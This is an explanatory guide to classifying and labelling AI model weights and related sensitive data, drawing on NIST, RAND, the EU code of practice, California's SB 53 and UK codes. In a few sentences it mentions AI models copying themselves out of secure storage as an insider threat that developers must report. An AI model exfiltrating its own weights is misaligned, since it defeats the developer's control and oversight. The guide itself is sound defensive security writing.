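# Classifying and Labelling Model Weights and Other Sensitive AI Data at Creation

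## What classification, labels and model weights are

Information classification means sorting an organisation's information by the harm a leak would cause. Labelling means recording the result on each item, or in a separate register, so that people and software can handle the item accordingly. Governments long did this by stamping paper files, and companies now do it with customer records, contracts and source code. An AI developer holds all of these, as well as the weights of its models. Weights are files of numbers, often very expensive to produce, that let anyone with a copy and enough computing power run the model.

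Organisations use classification terms loosely. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2023) tried to settle their meanings in *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for government and industry. NIST published the report, also known as IR 8496, as a draft on 15 November 2023 and stopped taking comments the following January. Its publication history shows nothing after that, and NIST's cybersecurity centre still lists it as an initial public draft. The definitions are clear enough to use, but they are still proposals.

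### The terms

An asset is an information-based resource such as a database, document, webpage or service. A classification scheme is an organisation's full set of categories for its assets. A classification policy is the scheme plus a description of each category, precise enough for a person or program to recognise which assets belong in it. A label, sometimes called a tag, is metadata (information about an asset, such as its author or creation date) that stands for one classification.

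Handling rules are the protections that a classification requires. Newhouse and colleagues call them data protection requirements. In their example, the requirements are to encrypt the asset in storage and in transit, use a mechanism that detects tampering, limit access to members of one group, and keep the asset for at least two years.

For example, the scheme might have a category for the weights of unreleased models, and the policy might define that category as any weights file that a training job on the main cluster writes. The label would be a field attached to the file. The handling rules would cover encryption, a short list of people with access, and a log of every read.

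Most of the categories in the NIST draft are types, and one asset can belong to several. For example, an asset can be an employee record, created in-house and about a US person, and the organisation then has to meet the combined requirements of all three classifications. Many organisations also rank their assets by sensitivity, for instance as Public, Internal, Restricted and Highly restricted. A rank is quick to apply and easy to remember, but it leaves out information. Newhouse and colleagues point out that people can rarely work out which protections apply from the label "sensitive data" alone, whereas "protected health information" is specific enough to support a rule such as barring certain records from certain business partners. Finer categories take more effort to assign, and each organisation has to decide how much effort is worthwhile.

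### The five functions

The NIST draft divides the work of classification into five functions, which run roughly in order.

An organisation begins by defining its policy. Three groups usually have to take part: the business owner, who knows what the asset is for; compliance staff, who know the law; and technology owners, who run the systems that store it. At an AI developer, these might be the head of a training team, the legal department and the infrastructure engineers. If the policy is vague, two people may read it differently and so protect the same kind of file differently.

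Next the organisation identifies its assets. It may create an asset, such as a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training); discover one, such as a forgotten copy on a research server; or receive one from outside, such as a dataset from a contractor. Newhouse and colleagues advise classifying each asset as close to that moment as possible. They also advise classifying most imported assets afresh, even those that arrive with labels, because the sender may have made a mistake and the recipient may have legal duties that the sender lacks.

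A person or program then has to decide which classifications apply. For a database with fixed fields, the designers can make this decision once, in advance. Free-form material such as documents and videos is harder to classify, so organisations combine clues from metadata (file name, author, location), automated inspection of the content, and human judgement, which is difficult to apply consistently at scale. The format and size of a weights file show that it contains a model, but a keyword search won't find a secret among a trillion numbers, and how dangerous the model is depends on facts outside the file, such as test results. Whoever classifies weights therefore has to work almost entirely from metadata.

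Labelling links a classification to an asset, for example by binding the two cryptographically or listing both in a catalogue. The labels also need protection, because anyone who can edit or delete a label can change how systems treat the file. Newhouse and colleagues say that keeping labels with data as it moves is one of the largest challenges in data classification for most organisations, and they know of no technique that works everywhere.

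In the last step, monitoring, the organisation watches each asset for changes that would call for a different label. For documents, these are changes to the text. A finished weights file does not change, so an AI developer has to watch for events around it, such as a new evaluation that reveals an unexpected capability, or a decision to publish.

### Why handling rules live somewhere else

Each classification points to a set of handling rules kept separate from the scheme and the policy, which contain no protections themselves. Newhouse and colleagues recommend this separation because classifications and handling rules change at different speeds. In their example, the legal definition of protected health information stays the same while the systems that store such records, and the controls that protect them, change.

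Keeping the rules in one place lets a security team change an encryption method by editing one entry, and the new rule then applies to every asset with that classification. If every label specified the method, the team would have to edit the label on every file. Newhouse and colleagues also want version numbers on both the policy and the rules, so that people and software can spot a classification that is out of date.

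Their claim that classifications hardly change is more convincing for types than for ranks. Weights are always weights, but their sensitivity can quickly drop to nothing. RAND, a US research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has released it publicly. Sensitivity can also rise, if testers find that a model has an unexpected capability. A developer that ranks its models therefore has to plan for changes to the labels as well as to the rules.

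### Model weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers in that arithmetic. Training starts with largely arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. The trained weights encode what the model can do.

Training is the expensive part of developing a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and a rival who wanted to reproduce either would also have needed the data and the know-how. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this and needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network) to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.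 The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further for any purpose.

A stolen model loses value over time. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Part of what a thief gets is a head start, so protection that made sense in the month training ended may look excessive two years later.

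The size of a weights file follows from simple arithmetic: multiply the number of parameters by the space each one takes. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters fills

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

Storing each number in 4 bits, or half a byte, shrinks the same model to 0.5 TB. Engineers call this quantization, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. For example, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format, which comes to about 1.4 TB, plus a little for the scaling factors that the format needs. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, the Chinese company put those weights online on 27 July 2026, so the right label for that file is Public.

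RAND counts size as an advantage for the defender, because very large files are easier to monitor and harder to copy unnoticed. The advantage is modest. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer 2 TB in about four and a half hours and 0.5 TB in a little over one hour, and either amount fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### Algorithmic insights

Weights are also easier to protect because they can stay in a few places. Even for modest security, RAND advises keeping them on servers, never on laptops, and gathering all copies on a limited number of systems that control and monitor access. This works because few people need to read the raw numbers. Most uses need only an interface that accepts a query and returns the model's output.

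The know-how behind the models is much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a model more cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements together halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models.

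Insights are found in code on developers' machines, design documents, chat threads, slides for management and the memories of researchers, who may change employers. Some can be conveyed in a single sentence. Participants in the workshop behind the report thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design most current language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call.

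Stolen weights also benefit a thief differently from stolen insights. The weights can be used at once, but they are only one model. An insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who obtained the method before its publication would not have had a model to run, but could have made each later model markedly more usable. Insights are also harder to classify, because a developer can label a weights file or a document that describes an insight, but not a conversation in which someone shares one.

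### RAND's security levels

The protection an asset needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers in that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights, with different measures at each level.

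| Level | Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional and opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | OC3, organised crime and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
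| SL4 | OC4, standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The most capable states, on their few highest priorities |

The claims about protection get weaker at the higher levels. A system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most operations in the matching class, while SL5 is defined only as a level at which someone "could plausibly" claim this, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The scale rests heavily on the judgement of experts, about thirty interviewees for weights and twenty participants for insights. They largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the upper levels for weights. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every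 attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are best read as a shared vocabulary for the threat. A developer may aim at different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights.

### What a label might add

One view is that a label on the main weights file is nearly redundant, because staff at an AI developer already know that the weights of its best model are sensitive. Much of what RAND recommends for storing weights at SL2 and SL3, such as dedicated machines, encryption and tight limits on access, protects the place where the weights are kept. A security team can apply these measures as soon as it knows which machines hold the weights. RAND's benchmark for insights adds formal sensitivity classification only at SL3.

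Model weights become harder to protect once there are copies or modified versions of the file. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways that attackers bypass a security system, and warns that one such copy is enough for a theft even where the rest of the security is comprehensive. An engineer who compresses a model for a test and leaves the result on another server knows what the file is. The backup software that copies it that night has no information about what it contains, and a colleague who finds it a year later may not know either. *Data Classification Practices* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2026) observes of data in general that organisations may not know where all their data are or how sensitive they are. This raises a harder version of the central question: what does a label add to the protection of an asset that everyone already knows is sensitive, and does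 it still add anything once the asset is somewhere people may not recognise it?

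## Find out which laws and commitments cover the weights

Laws and public commitments limit a developer's choice of what its labels record. The EU and California have set security duties for the weights of the most capable models, and most large developers have published their own commitments. The duties depend on facts about particular files, such as whether the developer has released the model, how much computing power went into it and where the copies are. Someone has to track these facts, and a label is an obvious place to record them, though neither the EU's code of practice nor California's law requires developers to label weights or rank them by sensitivity.

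Compliance staff therefore first need to list the duties and establish which assets each one covers, whether it binds the company, and how specific it is. Specificity affects the work most. A duty to provide "adequate" security leaves nearly every choice to the developer, but a developer that has to keep a register of every copy fails an audit if the register omits one server that holds a copy.

### The EU's duty and the code behind it

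The EU's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) legally requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for those models, but the clause does not define "adequate". General-purpose models can competently do a wide range of tasks, and systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable of them.

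The details are in a code that independent experts wrote to accompany the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that developers can use it to demonstrate compliance. Developers who don't sign must prove compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with weights.

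That chapter, also available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The glossary describes these outside attackers in almost the same words as RAND's class OC3, so the minimum is close to SL3. It defines insider threats to include AI models trying to copy themselves out and accidental leaks.

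Signatories have to consider a model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones, and they may phase in protections as capabilities grow. A developer can therefore use different levels of protection, with a lower level for an early checkpoint of a modest model than for the finished version of a dangerous one, as long as it can tell which file is which.

The Act and the code differ on when protection starts. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, while the code applies to the whole life of a model and has a section on unreleased weights. The code is the safer guide, because a developer that relied on the Act's narrower wording might leave its newest model out of the scheme during the months when a theft would harm it most.

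### The register of copies

For unreleased weights, the code sets six objectives and pairs each with a measure. The first objective is accountability for all copies on all devices. The measure is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". The others are:

- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys on a dedicated security chip
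- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off
- where appropriate, hardware that shields the weights while the model runs
- limits on who can enter data centres and other sensitive sites.

The developer also has to authorise each person and piece of software that can access the weights, and recheck those permissions at least every six months.

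A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains the choice in its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. A company could in principle do without the register, but it is hard to think of a substitute that would account for every copy. Most companies will probably find it easier to keep a register.

The register lists the places where copies of the weights are held. The code does not require it to show how sensitive each copy is, so a company could keep it as a spreadsheet without labelling any files. A server that holds a stray compressed copy belongs in the register, but it will be missed unless the engineer who made the copy reports it or a program recognises the file as weights. If the software that writes the file also labels it, a second program can build the register from the labels. The code therefore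 gives developers a practical reason to label weights, although it does not require them to.

The code's definition of a model also affects what the label should record. It generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version and any variant of it with few or no safety measures. Developers often keep such a variant for testing, and a scheme that covered only the version on sale would miss it.

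Under the other provision, the security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Deletion is harder to prove than publication, since the weights still exist if one backup is forgotten. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Each strong open release, such as Kimi K3 in July 2026, can therefore exempt some older closed models without any action by their developers. The exemption alone doesn't justify changing their labels to Public, because the weights may still be worth money to a competitor. The developer should record that the exemption applies and have a person decide on any regrading.

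### Documents that compliance creates

A company that follows the code also writes new documents that a thief would want. Signatories must keep a detailed description of the model's architecture and of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Their report to the AI Office covers the techniques they plan to use over the next six months and the security measures protecting the weights. It must also explain any important change in the risk landscape. The code's examples of such changes include new architectures that materially improve efficiency and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models.

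Much of this is algorithmic insight, organized and explained for outsiders. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A report like this may reveal more about how to build the next model than the current model's weights do, yet the code's detailed storage rules apply to weights. The legal team might well keep the report in an ordinary shared folder with its other filings, so the classification policy should list these documents by name.

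If someone steals weights, or a model copies itself out of secure storage, a signatory has five days from learning of its model's involvement to send a first report. The report has to identify the model and describe what the company knows of the chain of events. An investigator who finds that two terabytes left a server at night needs to know quickly what was in them. A label or register entry lets the investigator find out in a few minutes. Otherwise, the company has to find whoever wrote the file, and that person may have left.

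### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is binding, but it lets developers decide most of what goes into the risk framework it requires. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. These provisions don't require an inventory, classification levels or labels.

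"Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations, and the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. For example, suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning:

8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

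The improved model is above the threshold, although the base model was below it. Nobody can tell this from either file, so the running total has to be passed on from each version to the next. It would make a good label field.

The definition of a frontier developer also includes a company that has started training and intends to use that much computing power, so the law can cover a company before it has a finished model to test. Staff could give the weights a provisional label based on the planned size of the run and correct it if the run stopped early.

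The part of SB 53 that matters most for labelling may be the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. A large developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company writes in its framework that it labels every weights file at creation, labelling becomes a legal duty and each unlabelled checkpoint is a possible violation. A cautious lawyer would keep the published text general and put the labelling scheme in an internal policy, which is understandable but gives outsiders less to check.

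Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. One framework may therefore exist as two assets that are easy to mix up because their names are nearly the same, one labelled Public and the other Restricted or higher.

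SB 53's rules on weight theft are weaker than the EU code's. Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone would fall outside that category, but a signatory of the EU code would have to report it within five days. A company subject to both should keep records that let it meet the shorter deadline.

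### Federal controls in the United States

The US government came closest to classifying weights itself through export law. In January 2025 a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending them abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the US and close allies. Exporters would have had to decide whether each model fell under the entry. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

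A developer that added an export field to its labels for that entry need not delete it, because SB 53 uses the same threshold and export rules change often. BIS (2026) announced another rule on 15 November 2026, to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting advanced chips and servers remotely through data centres in third countries. The announcement is about hardware and doesn't mention weights, but it gives developers a reason to record which country a model runs in and who can access the machines from elsewhere. The EU register already supplies the country.

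The Trump administration also has a framework for AI models, but it had not released the text as of October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any developer that has the framework should have its lawyers turn it into plain instructions for engineers, who may not be allowed to read the original. Other developers cannot derive handling rules from a text they have not seen, but they can require staff to ask the legal department before sending weights or giving special access to a foreign government.

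Most of these controls cannot be applied once the weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls still work only at the right chokepoints. A developer can reverse any other regrading, such as a mistaken move from Highly restricted to Restricted, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded. A change to Public therefore deserves a second signature.

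### The United Kingdom's voluntary codes

British guidance first covered frontier models and later widened to AI products in general. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The document set out nine groups of practices, one of which was security controls, including the protection of weights. It also listed questions for developers to consider as models grow more capable, such as what level of security a model warrants while it is still in development. A developer answers this question by assigning a sensitivity level. The government described the document as a menu of ideas. It was not binding and is now mainly of historical interest.

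The current guidance began with *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, in which the UK government proposed a voluntary code that it would then take to an international standards body. The consultation took place between May and August 2024, according to the government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, dates the finished code to 31 January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, first published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025.

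The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* applies to ordinary software vendors that offer AI services as well as to the largest laboratories. One of its principles is that developers should identify, track and protect their assets, which includes keeping an inventory. This inventory is broader than the EU register because it covers assets such as training data and software as well as weights. A company can keep one list for both purposes if it labels each entry by asset type.

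### What the developers have promised

Companies began publishing their own safety policies in 2023, before any of these laws applied to them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). All but that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, include measures to keep unauthorised people away from model weights. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Companies revise these documents, and SB 53 requires large developers to review theirs every year and publish material changes within 30 days, so a compliance list should give each policy's version and the date someone last checked it.

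All three companies tie protection to what a model can do. Anthropic sets "Capability Thresholds", each with safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it. OpenAI has two ranks, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs appropriate security controls during development, but needs safeguards against misuse only by release. A model that reaches Critical needs both during development. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

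The thresholds are similar but not interchangeable. For biological weapons, Anthropic's lower threshold is significant help to people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm people with low to medium resources could do with the model. A model might meet one threshold but not another, so a label that records only "high biological risk" would not show which commitment applies. The policy version and test date also belong next to the result.

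None of the nine elements that METR found in common across the policies concerns classifying or labelling files. This is weak evidence about what the companies do internally, since a list of common elements would leave out a practice that only one company described, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Among METR's excerpts, Microsoft's policy comes closest to a classification scheme. The company rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to choose protections. These ratings are much like sensitivity levels, but they apply to the model, so someone still has to connect the rating to each file that contains a copy.

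The list of common elements also has no separate entry for algorithmic insights. A developer's main reason to protect its training methods will be commercial self-interest, since neither SB 53's cybersecurity clause nor the EU code's storage rules cover them.

### A list to work from

A developer could meet the duties on weights without using levels, by treating every weights file as Highly restricted from the first checkpoint until publication. This is reasonable for a company with one model and a handful of copies, and it avoids arguments about categories. It becomes burdensome when hundreds of researchers and several outside evaluators need different versions every day. A company that took this approach would still have to record release status, total training compute, location and test results. Those facts determine when the duties start and stop, so the case for recording them is stronger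 than the case for ranking every file.

The table pairs each duty with examples of evidence an auditor could request. These examples are suggestions, except where a law or code specifies the record.

| Source and status | Asset | Duty | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; binding | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity protection | The written Security Goal, and tests against the attackers it lists |
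| EU code, storage rules; voluntary | Unreleased weights, in every copy | Register of devices and locations, or an equivalent; encryption; access checks every six months | The register, compared with a fresh search of storage; the last two access reviews |
| EU code, documentation; voluntary | Architecture descriptions, evaluation records and reports to the AI Office | Keep the architecture and evaluation records for ten years; report stolen weights within five days | Where these documents are stored and who can open them; a timed rehearsal of an incident report |
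| SB 53; binding on large frontier developers | Unreleased weights of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish security practices and follow them | The current framework, with proof of each practice; compute totals for each model version; unredacted originals |
| US export entry 4E091; rescission announced in May 2025 | Weights of closed models | None enforced | A dated note that the legal team has checked the current rules |
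| BIS remote-access rule; binding | Advanced chips and servers | Limits on remote access through third countries | A list of data centres by country, and of who can use them remotely |
| US framework described by Conner; unpublished | Unclear | Unclear | A record of legal approval for any access given to a foreign government |
| UK code; voluntary | AI assets in general | Keep an inventory; track and protect assets | The inventory, with a sample of entries traced to real files |
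| Developers' policies compared by METR; voluntary, but SB 53 binds large developers to their published frameworks | Weights of models that reach a capability threshold | Stronger security as capabilities rise | The latest test result, the policy version, and the date on which protections changed |

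## Set the levels and assign each kind of asset to one

The duties in the table above mostly leave the developer to decide how sensitive each asset is. It could rate the impact of a security failure, as US federal agencies do for ordinary information. It could rate the damage to the state, as governments do for their secrets, or the harm to the business, as most companies do. Nobody designed these approaches for model weights, and each misses something important about them.

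### Rating the impact of a failure

US agencies use FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), to rate information that is not a national security secret, and companies may use it too. An agency considers three kinds of failure separately. A loss of confidentiality means that someone sees information without permission, a loss of integrity means that someone changes or destroys it without permission, and a loss of availability means that the people who need it can't reach or use it.

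The agency rates each failure low, moderate or high. Low means a limited effect, such as a minor financial loss. Moderate means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss or harm to people that falls short of death or life-threatening injury. High means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as people dying or the organisation being unable to perform one of its main functions. Confidentiality can also be rated "not applicable" (NA) if the information is already public.

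For the weights of a developer's best closed model, the ratings might be

(confidentiality HIGH, integrity HIGH, availability HIGH).

A thief could run the model, a tampered copy could misbehave for every customer, and losing all copies would shut down the product. If the developer later publishes the weights, the ratings become (NA, HIGH, HIGH). People who download the model still need to know that nobody has altered it. A single ranking hides this need, because a file labelled Public appears to require no protection.

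A computer system usually holds several types of information. Under NIST's high-water mark rule, the system gets the highest rating that any of them has for each kind of failure. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data rated (NA, HIGH, HIGH) and routine administrative information rated (LOW, LOW, LOW). The system therefore starts at (LOW, HIGH, HIGH). The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to MODERATE, because a leak about the system itself could do more harm than a leak of either type of data. A later standard, FIPS 200, uses the highest of the three ratings as the overall level, so this system is rated HIGH.

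Suppose an AI developer's research cluster holds public datasets, routine logs and one forgotten checkpoint of its best model. The checkpoint makes the whole cluster HIGH for confidentiality, and researchers who have never opened the file have to work under restrictions meant for it. The developer can tighten security on the cluster, but moving the checkpoint is usually much cheaper.

The high-water mark can also be too low, because it never exceeds the rating of the most sensitive single item. A dozen design notes might each be rated moderate but together explain how to train the model. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), which sets the UK government's levels, warns that collections of information from its lowest tier may need additional controls.

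For weights, the bigger problem is that the top rating, HIGH, is too broad. It starts at major financial loss, so it covers both the plan for a large acquisition and a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. There are also far too many combinations of ratings for staff to learn, since four values for confidentiality and three each for integrity and availability make 36. A developer could use confidentiality alone to set the level that people see, and store the other two ratings as extra fields for the software that checks and backs up files.

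### Rating the damage to the state

Executive Order 13526 sets the current US levels for national security secrets. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. Companies could usefully copy this requirement by having anyone who wants the top level for an asset write a sentence or two on who might misuse it and how.

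The definitions still leave room for disagreement. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) describes how the State Department may approve a document for release and the CIA may still insist that it stay secret. The article attributes this to a lack of objective standards and calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague. "Serious harm to the company" is no clearer, so a developer's definitions need examples from its own files.

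The UK has three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and defines each by the likely attackers as well as the damage a leak would cause. A leak of OFFICIAL information should cause no more than moderate damage in most cases. Some states may try to steal it, but the Cabinet Office accepts that protection at this tier is "proportionate rather than guaranteed". At SECRET, the expected attackers include capable states, serious organised criminals and insiders. At TOP SECRET, the Cabinet Office assumes that hostile states will prioritise getting the information and spend heavily on it over long periods.

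The UK tiers therefore work somewhat like RAND's attacker classes. SECRET corresponds roughly to OC3 and OC4, and TOP SECRET to OC5. Agencies using FIPS 199 instead rate impact alone and consider specific threats later, when they refine their security controls (Radack, 2004, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*).

I think the UK approach suits weights better, though this is a close call.

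A leaked database of customer records and a leaked file of weights might do similar financial harm, but criminals are more likely to steal the records, while foreign intelligence agencies are more likely to steal the weights. A level that reflects the likely attacker helps the security team decide what protection to buy. The drawback is that a company knows little about what foreign agencies want, and their interests can change without warning.

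A company can't apply government levels to its own files. The US order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. A developer that holds government secrets has to keep the official marking on them and follow the official rules, whatever its own scheme requires.

### Rating the harm to the business

Many companies follow ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Control 5.12 in its 2022 edition requires an organisation to classify information according to its needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability and the requirements of interested parties, such as customers and regulators. Control 5.13 requires labelling procedures that match the scheme. Neither control specifies how many levels to use or what to call them, so compliance reveals little about how a company ranks its weights.

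Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' benchmark for SL3 includes a formal policy with labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", and criteria that reflect both the competitive impact of a leak and the security risks.

An AI developer should ask how much a competitor would gain from an asset and how much harm someone could do to outsiders with it, then set the level by the worse answer. Suppose researchers fine-tune a mediocre model on virology data to find out how dangerous it could become. The resulting model has almost no commercial value, so a purely commercial ranking would place it near the bottom, even though a thief might do great harm with it.

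### How many levels to have

The NIST draft points out that finer categories allow finer protection but take more work to apply. There is little evidence on how well people cope with additional levels. In 2014, the UK government cut its levels from six, ranging from UNCLASSIFIED to TOP SECRET, to three. According to Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?*, one aim was to make it easier to classify information correctly, but that doesn't show that staff made fewer mistakes afterwards.

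The UK also kept some finer distinctions. Staff add "-SENSITIVE" to OFFICIAL information that is not for release and would interest attackers, activists or the media, which gives them four ranks in practice. They can also add handling instructions, codewords and national caveats.

If a scheme has too few levels, every file can end up with the same label, which then doesn't help anyone tell files apart. Registers of Scotland, which keeps the country's land registers, holds nothing above OFFICIAL. Its *Information classification policy* (2026) adopts the UK scheme but sensibly drops the requirement to mark every document. A "Confidential" label is similarly uninformative at an AI developer that puts it on all its research.

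A level is worth having if it changes how people or software handle the asset. If staff treat Restricted and Highly restricted files identically, the company should merge the two levels or change the rules. Each additional level adds a boundary for people to disagree about. Four levels are a reasonable starting point for an AI developer: Public for what it releases, Internal for everyday work, Restricted for material that only some teams should see, and a top level small enough that the company can afford very expensive protection for it.

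### Compartments and codewords

An asset's level shows how much harm a leak would do, but not who needs access. An engineer who looks after the company's most sensitive weights may have no reason to read its equally sensitive research plans. Compartments restrict access to the people who need it. A person can open an asset only if their clearance is at least as high as its level and they belong to every compartment on its label.

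At SL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend only an informal practice in which managers share sensitive research with the teams that need it. At SL3, each compartment has a written scope, a list of authorised people and a codeword that gives no hint of the contents. For example, a thief who sees a folder named ALPINE can't tell from the name that it holds a new training method. Staff use the codeword in access systems, work tickets and confidentiality agreements. The key that matches codewords to contents is itself sensitive.

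Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the effect of compartments with an invented company. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the efficiency of a new training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. With compartments, the recipe is in one called ALPINE, and Chen has access to another called SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE authorises a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe, and the company logs the transfer. A thief who takes over Chen's account then gets the summary but not the recipe.

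Companies might draw boundaries between model architecture and methods for running models cheaply, or between current capabilities and future research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tighter boundaries around techniques that transfer easily to other models or will stay valuable for a long time.

The case for compartments rests on expert opinion and scenarios like this one, not on measured reductions in theft. The workshop participants strongly agreed that algorithmic insights need compartments, but they disagreed about whether the security measures that reduce productivity most are worth it. Chen has to wait for her summary, and she might have spotted something in the full recipe that the people who wrote it missed.

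Compartments also multiply the number of possible labels. With four levels and two compartments, a Public asset has no compartment, and an asset at any other level can have neither, either one or both:

1 + (3 × 4) = 13 possible labels.

A third compartment raises the total to 1 + (3 × 8) = 25. A developer should therefore start with very few compartments and add another only when it can name the people the new boundary would keep out.

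### Who decides

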